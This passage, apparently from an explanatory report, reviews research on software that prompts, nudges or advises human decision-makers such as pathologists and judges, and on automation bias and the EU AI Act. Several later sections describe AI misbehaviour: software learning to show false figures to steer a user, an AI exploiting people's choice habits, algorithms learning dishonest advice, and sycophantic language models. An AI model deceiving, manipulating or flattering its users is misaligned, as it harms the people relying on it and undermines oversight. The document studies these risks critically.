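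The results fit this pattern. Noti and Chen counted estimates above 30 per cent as predictions of a violation. Among defendants who kept to their terms, participants wrongly rated 38.0 per cent as high-risk with constant advice and 22.9 per cent with the learned policy. The share of violators wrongly rated as low-risk rose from 41.8 to 51.4 per cent. Whether this is an improvement depends on how a court weighs needless detention against missed violations.

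Noti and Chen treat the omniscient group's score as the most that a better policy could achieve. No real policy could reach that score, because the omniscient policy's choice of when to show advice revealed the outcome. If a participant entered 20 and the policy showed advice of 40, the advice could be closer to the outcome only if the defendant had violated the terms. A participant who understood this could have entered 100.

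People adopted advice much more often when they saw it less often, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. Within the random group, participants who happened to receive less advice also tended to follow it more (a correlation of −0.23). The comparison with constant advice is weaker evidence for the effect, because the prompts also differed. Participants in the learned and omniscient groups read that their estimate was likely to have a high error, and all three groups with selective advice chose between accepting the advice and editing their estimate. Participants who always saw advice were just shown the program's figure and could update their estimate.

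Constant advice also changed how people judged cases before they saw the advice. People without advice gave a risk of zero in 10.5 per cent of cases and were more accurate than usual in those cases. The risk program never predicted zero, and people who always saw its estimates gave a risk of zero in only 2.2 per cent of cases. With the learned policy, the rate was 11.0 per cent. Selective advice seems to preserve more of people's own way of judging, which matters if they are to add anything to the program's estimates.

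### Choosing among four kinds of help

Reinforcement learning extends this idea to several kinds of help. It trains a program to choose an action in each situation based on the rewards that followed earlier actions. The program can learn while people use it, but trying out poor kinds of help on real decisions is risky. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) therefore used the offline version, which learns from recorded decisions.

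They first collected data from 142 people who chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. A simulated AI was right on 75 per cent of the questions where it could help. For each topic, the software randomly chose one of four actions: giving no help, showing an explanation without a recommendation, showing a recommendation with an explanation, or showing a button that revealed both.

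The state, meaning what the policy knew about the situation, had five parts:

- whether the person scored high or low on need for cognition (how much they enjoy demanding thought)
- which of four considerations, such as safety or the person's goal, decided the question
- whether the AI was right
- how well the person had done on earlier questions of this type
- how well they had done on three questions at the start

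The first, third, fourth and fifth parts had two values each, which makes 64 possible states. For each pairing of a state s and an action a, the program keeps a value Q(s, a), the reward it expects. After each recorded question it adjusts that value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − Q(s, a))

Here α is the size of the adjustment and γ is the weight on later rewards. For the accuracy policy, the reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and γ was 0. If Q is 0.60, α is 0.1 and the person answers correctly, Q rises to 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.64. After many rounds, Q roughly matches the share of people in that state who answered correctly with that help, and the policy picks the help with the highest share. For the learning policy, the reward depended on whether the person later answered a test question on the same topic without help, and γ was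 0.99.

Buçinca and colleagues tested the policies in experiments with 316 and 964 people.

| | Lower need for cognition | Higher need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy, compared with always showing a recommendation and explanation | More right answers in both experiments | More right answers in both experiments |
| Accuracy policy, where people clearly beat the AI alone | Second experiment (77% against 73%) | First experiment (75% against 71%) |
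| Learning policy, compared with the accuracy policy on later unaided questions | Better in the first experiment, no clear difference in the second | No clear difference in either |

These gains in accuracy depended on giving the policy information that no real system would have, namely whether the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification is unrealistic. The policy mostly showed recommendations when the AI was right and withheld them when it was wrong. Because there were only two sets of exercises to choose from, the information that a recommendation was wrong was enough to identify the right answer. Even so, the benefit was limited. In the first experiment, people who enjoy thinking were right 59 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent of the time with the policy. They would have scored about 88 per cent if they had followed every correct recommendation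 and still got 59 per cent of the other questions right.

For people low in need for cognition, the accuracy policy treated the button as almost equivalent to no help, because in the recorded data they pressed it only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the others.

Helping people learn can also conflict with protecting them from wrong advice. In the second experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. An explanation without a recommendation can still point to an answer. For example, an explanation that running makes the most of someone's fitness points to the set of exercises that includes running, even when the person's goal is flexibility. These participants may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing.

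A deployable policy has to rely on things it can observe, such as the program's confidence or the operator's behaviour. Rastogi and colleagues gave people more time when the AI's confidence was low, but this barely helped unless they also showed people the confidence. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested software that gave reasons for the advice when the operator's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. Among lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent. The result is encouraging, but 38 per cent is the best case, and high trust is not a mistake when the program is reliable.

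### Making the right information cheap

Software can also steer people by making information easier or harder to find. In *Optimal nudging*, Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) assume that people make sensible decisions given the effort that thinking takes. On this view, a pathologist who skips part of a slide may have reasonably judged that looking there was not worth the time.

Suppose option A is worth 75 points, and option B is equally likely to be worth 45 or 95. B is worth 70 on average, so a person who doesn't look further will choose A. Looking up B's value has a one in two chance of revealing a gain of 20 points, so it is worth 10 points on average. A sensible person won't look if doing so deducts 12 points, but will if a nudge reduces the deduction to 8. They then end up with 95 − 8 = 87 points if B is worth 95, but if B is worth 45, they keep A and end up with 75 − 8 = 67, which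 is less than the 75 they would have had without the nudge.

The method of Callaway and colleagues turns this reasoning into a calculation:

1. Model the decision as a sequence of beliefs and mental steps. Each step costs something and improves the person's beliefs, and at some point the person stops and chooses.
2. Define the possible nudges. In their example, these reduce the cost of some steps within a fixed budget.
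3. Choose a goal, such as the value of the final choice minus the cost of thinking.
4. Search for the nudge that best achieves this goal.

The prediction in the last step requires a model of how people decide what to look at. Callaway and colleagues assume that people pick what to look at next as if they had to make their final choice immediately afterwards. This model is much easier to compute than a perfect plan and fits people's behaviour in this kind of task nearly as well.

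An experiment tested the method in a game where participants' clicks showed which information they considered. It recruited 150 people, who chose among six options, each with three possible payoffs. A random draw determined which payoff they received. They could click to reveal hidden payoffs, and each click cost one point. For each problem, the software used six points to lower the cost of revealing some payoffs, allocating the points either by the method or at random.

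| Average points per problem | Random reductions | Calculated reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from the choice | 85.54 | 93.14 |
| Spent on clicks | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Net earnings | 81.55 | 89.66 |

People chose better and spent less on information. But the program used the hidden payoffs to calculate which information would improve the choice, and made that information cheap. With the same payoffs, it could have named the best option instead. A real system would have to estimate which information is likely to matter, so some of its nudges would turn out like the one that left the person with 67 points.

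Pathology software could apply the idea by opening each slide at the region most likely to change the estimate. The pathologist would save some searching and could still look anywhere else. But the designers would have to infer the first step's model from behaviour, because a pathologist's thinking is mostly invisible, whereas clicks in a game show exactly what a person has learned.

### A tutor for planning

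A nudge stops helping once it is removed. In 2022, Frederick Callaway, Falk Lieder and colleagues published a tutor that teaches people how to plan, using a similar model that accounts for the effort of thinking. Participants chose a route through a map where each stop added or subtracted points, and they could pay to see what a stop was worth before setting off. In one version, the largest gains and losses lay at the end of the routes. The best strategy was to inspect the destinations first and work backwards, but people tend to plan forwards from where they are.

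The researchers computed the best strategy, and the tutor compared each of the participant's clicks with it. After a poor click, the participant could see a better one and had to wait, with longer waits for worse mistakes. The feedback was therefore based on people's planning, which can be good even if a route turns out badly.

Practice with the tutor improved people's planning more than conventional training did. The benefit carried over to a harder task and lasted after the training. The tutor also worked in a second environment where a different strategy was best. The researchers could calculate the best strategy because they had designed the environments and knew how the rewards were distributed. A hospital would first need a comparable model of how tumour cells are distributed on slides and how much time or effort each look takes.

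### Too little data about people who change

Buçinca and colleagues had 142 people each answer 24 questions with varying help, which produced 3,408 answers. That is an average of about 13 answers for each combination of the 64 states and four kinds of help. A success rate based on 13 answers has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so chance must have influenced some of the policy's choices.

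Learning which prompt suits one operator is harder still. Suppose that one prompt corrects 50 per cent of a pathologist's wrong decisions and another corrects 40 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, a hospital would need nearly 400 wrong decisions with each prompt. A pathologist who judges 60 slides a day and gets six wrong would take about 130 working days to make enough errors for both prompts, and someone would have to find out which decisions were wrong. Pooling data from many people is faster, but it gives each operator the prompt that works best on average.

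A policy can also be used with people who differ from those in its training data. In Noti and Chen's training data, the risk program was more accurate than the person in 33 per cent of cases. In their new experiment, it was more accurate than people without advice in almost 48 per cent of cases. The researchers recruited both groups on the same website, but the people or the defendants must have differed.

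The policy may also change how operators behave. If advice appears only when a first estimate looks wrong, they may take its absence as a sign that they are right. But in the group with the learned policy, the program would have been closer than the person in about a fifth of the cases where its advice did not appear. The breast-screening readers who missed more cancers on unmarked images show the danger of treating missing advice as reassurance. Operators might also take less care over their first estimates, expecting the software to catch mistakes.

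People can also try to work out what a nudge is for. In *You should read this article—wink, wink, nudge, nudge*, Myers summarises a 2025 article by Szollosi, Wang-Ly and Newell arguing that people think about nudges and that nudges work best when they fit a person's understanding and motives. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out what people infer from a nudge. A pathologist who notices that the software always opens slides at regions dense with tumour might correct for this, and a policy trained on earlier behaviour would then predict the wrong response.

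### When the reward is agreement

Rewarding a policy whenever the operator accepts the program's advice can favour a policy that leaves people less accurate. A hospital that rarely learns whether estimates were right may do this anyway, because every computer system can record acceptance. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people adopted 68.3 per cent of the advice they saw at random times and only 30.5 per cent of the advice they saw every time, but they were more accurate on the quadratic score when they saw advice every time. A policy rewarded for the rate of acceptance would have chosen to show advice at random times.

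Such a policy could also make people with good judgement less accurate. Pathologist A overrode the program only when it was wrong. The policy would push A to accept all of the program's advice, and A's right answers would fall from 90 to 80 out of 100.

Rewarding accuracy avoids this but requires reliable answers for at least some cases. As when testing a bias detector, experts would have to check a random sample of slides, including some where the software had shown nothing. The policy could learn only from those slides, which would worsen the shortage of data.

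## What counts as rational, and who may steer the operator

A program that prompts people to revise their decisions needs a standard for telling good decisions from bad ones. Most experiments on algorithmic advice use accuracy, because their tasks have right answers. Outside experiments, operators may have aims besides accuracy, and they may object to a machine that changes their minds by whatever means work best.

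### Coherence, accuracy and aims

A machine could enforce at least three standards:

- Coherence: the operator's judgements don't contradict each other. A pathologist who thinks a sample is 70 per cent likely to be above the threshold and 40 per cent likely to be below it fails this standard, because the two figures add up to 110.
- Accuracy: the operator's judgements match the facts. Psychologists also call this correspondence.
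- Fit with aims: the decision serves what the operator or the institution is trying to achieve.

People can hold coherent beliefs and still be badly wrong. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig give an example in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* Someone who is 99 per cent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1 per cent sure that it does, is coherent. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that it does, and 1 per cent sure that it does not, is incoherent because the probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent, but is much closer to the truth. Researchers can therefore disagree about how well people reason simply because they apply different standards. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, credits this point to the psychologist Kenneth Hammond.

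### A judge who spares the young

Sawyer (2018), in *Breaking open the "black box"*, asks readers to imagine sentencing a 19-year-old woman whose friends drew her into stealing a car. Her youth is a reason for leniency, because her brain is still developing and friends are a strong influence at that age, but also for caution, because young people are more likely to commit crimes. A risk program may label her "high risk".

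Suppose a judge estimates that a young woman has a 50 per cent chance of reoffending and spares her prison, then jails a 40-year-old with an estimated 30 per cent chance for a similar offence. The estimates are coherent and may be accurate. The sentences fit the aim of punishing people less when they are less to blame, but they conflict with the aim of preventing as much crime as possible. A program designed only to prevent crime would flag both sentences.

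If the judge wants to spare the woman and therefore convinces himself that her risk is only 10 per cent, his forecast is inaccurate, but the sentence is the same as it would have been with an accurate one. A program could correct the forecast and leave the sentence to him. If he spares some 19-year-olds and jails others in the same circumstances, he is inconsistent by his own standard of mercy, and a program could point that out without recommending how merciful he should be.

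Something like the first case seems to have happened in Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges often departed from the recommendations, especially for young defendants. The table shows how young defendants' sentences changed relative to older defendants' sentences.

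| | Actual change | Simulated change if judges had always complied |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of prison or jail | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

The scores did not reduce the overall imprisonment of nonviolent offenders, and there was no robust evidence that they reduced reoffending. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict compliance would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for young offenders.

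They interpret the judges' departures as a sign of other aims, and suspect that earlier research overestimated how often judges mispredict risk. But judges might also be lenient towards young defendants because they underestimate their risk. Other aims are a plausible explanation, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence, but they don't rule out prediction mistakes in general. Rambachan found such mistakes among at least a fifth of New York judges, even when his test allowed judges to treat defendants differently by age.

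Some departures served no aim a court could defend. In the Virginia courts where the scores had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. A program that inferred judges' aims from their past sentences would learn this racial preference along with their leniency towards young defendants.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Inversion Problem* that designers train programs to predict what people do, but hope to learn what people would want or conclude on reflection. A program trained on a radiologist's quick diagnoses, for example, learns to predict those diagnoses rather than the ones the radiologist would reach on reflection. Someone therefore has to state the aims separately. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017)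 similarly advise designers to specify everything that counts as a gain or a loss in a decision. For sentencing, that means settling how much a defendant's youth should count before anyone programs a machine to flag lenient judges.

### Whether the biases are mistakes

In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2018) argues that many supposed biases are not errors at all, and that researchers also mistake random error for systematic bias. In his view, they take a rule from logic or statistics, assume it applies everywhere and blame people for breaking it.

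One such rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, points out that Leonard Savage, who gave this theory its formal basis, thought it applied only when people know all the possible outcomes and their consequences. When they don't, a simple rule of thumb can do better.

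Suppose a doctor must decide which of two patients is in more danger, using four warning signs with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The doctor could add up the weights for each patient, or take a shortcut and go by the most important sign that only one of them has. Both methods always choose the same patient, because each weight is larger than all the smaller ones combined (8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1). If the doctor has to estimate the weights from a few past cases, errors in the weights can make the sum less accurate than the shortcut. Arkes and colleagues cite a study of 51 sets of decisions. In that study, conditions that make this kind of shortcut agree with a weighted sum held in 90 to 97 per cent of comparisons.

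Critics of incoherence reply that it makes people easy to exploit. Suppose someone would rather have lottery ticket A than B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader sells them B for $5, gives them A in exchange for B, and then buys A back for $3. The person has lost $2 and has no ticket.

Arkes and colleagues searched for research on such reversals and found 1,036 articles, but only four had tested whether the reversals left people worse off. In one of the four, reversals fell from a third of participants' choices to fewer than 5 per cent after nine rounds of losing trades. Gigerenzer later wrote as if more than 1,000 studies had shown that reversals largely disappear when they cost money, which greatly overstates the evidence.

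The search mainly shows that few researchers looked for harms, and Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that this is not evidence that no harms exist. The participants in those experiments also saw their losses immediately, which pathologists rarely do.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that Gigerenzer had misrepresented their position and that people also make large, systematic errors when they judge frequencies, not only when they judge the probability of a single event. Gigerenzer (1996) answered in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* that his main objection was to the narrow standards researchers used to diagnose errors.

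Some errors are mistakes by either side's standard because they defeat the person's own aims. An asylum judge has no reason to reject an applicant because the previous one succeeded. The emergency doctors in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study wanted to find blocked arteries, but they relied too heavily on symptoms such as chest pain and left some high-risk patients untested. Gigerenzer judges a rule of thumb by how well it works in practice, and the doctors' rule sometimes failed that test.

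Coherence can also matter as a means to other ends, such as equal treatment in court. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment in which legal professionals and law students read files on rape cases with DNA evidence. When the files gave the reliability of the DNA test as conditional probabilities, 45 per cent of the professionals found the defendant guilty. When the files gave the same information as counts of people, 32 per cent did. Only 27 professionals took part, but the students' verdicts differed in the same direction (55 against 33 per cent). Defendants facing identical evidence could therefore get different verdicts depending on how an expert phrased it.

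### Nudging, boosting, persuading and manipulating

Counts also helped the professionals estimate the chance that the DNA came from the defendant. With counts, 68 per cent estimated it correctly, compared with 13 per cent with conditional probabilities. Teaching people to translate probabilities into counts is an example of boosting, which Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff contrasted with nudging in 2017. A boost gives people a skill they can use themselves, whereas a nudge changes the situation in which they choose.

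| Method | What software for pathologists might do | What remains when the hospital switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge | Highlight every estimate close to the 25 per cent threshold | Usually little |
| Boost | Train pathologists to distinguish inflamed tissue from tumour | The skill, as long as it lasts |
| Rational persuasion | Point to inflamed cells and explain why they may not be tumour | The reasons, if the pathologist remembers them |
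| Manipulation | Show a false figure to pull the estimate in the desired direction | Distrust, if the pathologist finds out |

Boosting can work quickly. Gigerenzer reports that 21 per cent of 160 gynaecologists could correctly interpret a positive mammogram before they learned to use counts, and 87 per cent could afterwards. Students who took a two-hour course improved from 10 to 90 per cent correct answers, and still scored 90 per cent three months later. He takes this as evidence against the claim, used by some governments to justify nudging, that people can't unlearn their biases.

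But these results concern a calculation that people can learn step by step. Training may help less with lapses of attention or too much faith in a machine. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and planted errors still misled them.

The boundaries between the methods are less clear than the table suggests. A highlight can draw attention to a good reason for looking again, whereas a preselected answer may succeed only because people are busy or don't notice it. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. On one common account, manipulation exploits weaknesses in a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons. A practical test is whether the influence would still work if the operator knew exactly how it worked.

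People often object to nudges because the nudger claims to know what is good for them. This objection is weaker for operators, because patients or defendants bear most of the consequences of an operator's decisions. A hospital can reasonably require its pathologists to re-examine doubtful slides. Deceiving them is harder to defend, even if it makes their estimates more accurate, because the hospital employs them to exercise their own judgement.

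### A model of someone's bias can serve either purpose

Software optimised only for the accuracy of the final estimate could learn to deceive its users. Suppose it predicts that a pathologist will always move halfway towards the figure it shows, a weight of advice of 0.5. The pathologist's first estimate is 50, and the software calculates that the right answer is 40. If it shows 40, the pathologist will enter 45, but if it shows a false figure of 30, the pathologist will enter 40, which is more accurate.

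A laboratory that earned money from each genetic test could use the same knowledge for profit. If it showed 30 to a pathologist whose first estimate was 22, the pathologist's final estimate would be 26, just above the threshold. Gulati and colleagues note that casinos, addictive apps and advertisers already exploit cognitive biases.

Schmauder, Karpus and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Nudging*, describe AI systems that learned to exploit people's habits without being told which habits to look for. In a 2020 experiment by Amir Dezfouli and colleagues, people chose between two options 100 times. Each option paid out in exactly 25 rounds, but an AI system decided which rounds. By timing the rewards to suit each person's behaviour, it led people to choose its target option 70 per cent of the time.

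One habit the system could exploit was participants' reliance on first impressions. Sticking with an option that has done well early on is often sensible, and these participants had no other information. The experiment therefore adds to Gigerenzer's argument that a rule of thumb is good only in suitable surroundings, because it suggests that whoever controls the surroundings can turn the rule into a weakness.

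Competition can also reward bad advice. Suppose two advisers know that the favourite wins 70 per cent of football matches. If both say so, a client has no reason to leave the established adviser for the new one. If the new adviser always backs the underdog, it will usually be wrong but will look better than its rival after every upset. In the experiments that Schmauder and colleagues review, human advisers learned this kind of dishonesty when they competed for clients, and so did algorithms in tests with simulated clients.

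Schmauder and colleagues want psychologists and cognitive scientists to help monitor such systems, because developers who see only that a nudge works may not know why it works or what side effects it has. Such monitoring would help with known human weaknesses, but they point out that an AI system could also find one that nobody has described. A hospital could at least forbid its software to show any figure except the software's best estimate, and keep a record of the figures shown for inspectors to check.

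### The adviser's own biases

A language model that checks people for bias may have biases of its own. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that language models giving advice on moral dilemmas had a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing over acting) than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might answer "no" both to a doctor who asks whether to report a colleague's mistake and to one who asks whether to keep quiet about it. The researchers traced both biases to the additional training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

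Software could check for coherence by putting the question to the model both ways and withholding the advice if the answers conflict. This would catch the tendency to answer "no" but not the omission bias, because answers that consistently favour inaction don't conflict.

Language models can also flatter their users by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants and linked it to training on human ratings, because people sometimes rate a response that matches their views above a correct one. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants trusted the flattering responses more and became more convinced they were in the right. Developers have since tried to reduce flattery, so these figures may not apply to current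 models.

An operator who asks a flattering model for a second opinion learns very little. Suppose a pathologist is 70 per cent sure that a sample is above the threshold. One model agrees with 80 per cent of the pathologist's right judgements and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4 and should raise the pathologist's confidence to 90 per cent. A flattering model agrees with 95 per cent of right judgements and 85 per cent of wrong ones, so its agreement should raise confidence only to 72 per cent. A pathologist who gives both models' agreement the same weight will be far too sure when the flattering one agrees.

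Hospitals can reduce this problem by having the model give its answer before it receives the pathologist's, the same remedy as asking operators to answer first. This can't prevent flattery in a conversation that the pathologist begins by defending an estimate.

### Who answers for a revised decision

Suppose a prompt leads a pathologist to change an estimate from 20, which was correct, to 30, and the laboratory reports a false negative as a result. The pathologist signed the report, the hospital chose the software and the developer decided when prompts appear. If investigators look only at the signature, they will blame the person who had the least influence over how the system works. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

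Recording the first estimate, the prompt and the revision would make it easier to see what went wrong, but it could also make operators more likely to give in to the prompt. A pathologist who follows a wrong prompt can blame the software, but if they dismiss a correct prompt, the record will show that they ignored a warning.

Such defensive decisions have a precedent in medicine. Arkes and colleagues describe an American doctor, Daniel Merenstein, who explained the benefits and harms of a prostate cancer test to a patient, in line with the evidence. The patient declined the test and later died of the disease. His family sued, and the case cost Merenstein's training programme $1 million. Merenstein then began recommending the test to all his male patients, even though he did not think this was best for them.

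An operator who always accepts a program's advice adds nothing to its accuracy and is not really supervising it. Such an operator can be hard to recognise, because careful operators also accept most advice from an accurate program. Suppose a program is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and a pathologist catches 60 per cent of these errors and otherwise agrees, so that they override only 3 per cent of the advice. On a day with 60 slides, there is about a 16 per cent chance that they override none, and their record for that day would look the same as that of a colleague who never checks.

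A hospital could test whether its pathologists are supervising the program by occasionally giving them old slides with wrong advice and counting how many errors each one catches. Using old slides puts no patient at risk. If a pathologist catches none of 20 planted errors, the hospital cannot claim that this person is supervising the program.

### The European rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on it automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Another article requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems,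 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, but The National Law Review reports that an amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028.

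In 2025, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued that the rule puts too much of the duty on providers, although automation bias also depends on how and where people use a system. A provider can write a warning about over-reliance, but a hospital decides how many slides each pathologist must judge in a day. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that authorities can enforce a requirement of awareness, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly. They propose that the Act's accompanying technical standards refer to current research on the bias.

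Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about instructions supports those doubts, because an operator can know about automation bias and still overlook a program's mistakes. Article 14 also mentions only relying on a system too much, although rejecting good advice can do just as much harm. A regulator cannot observe awareness, but it could ask a hospital how many planted errors its pathologists caught and how much correct advice they rejected.
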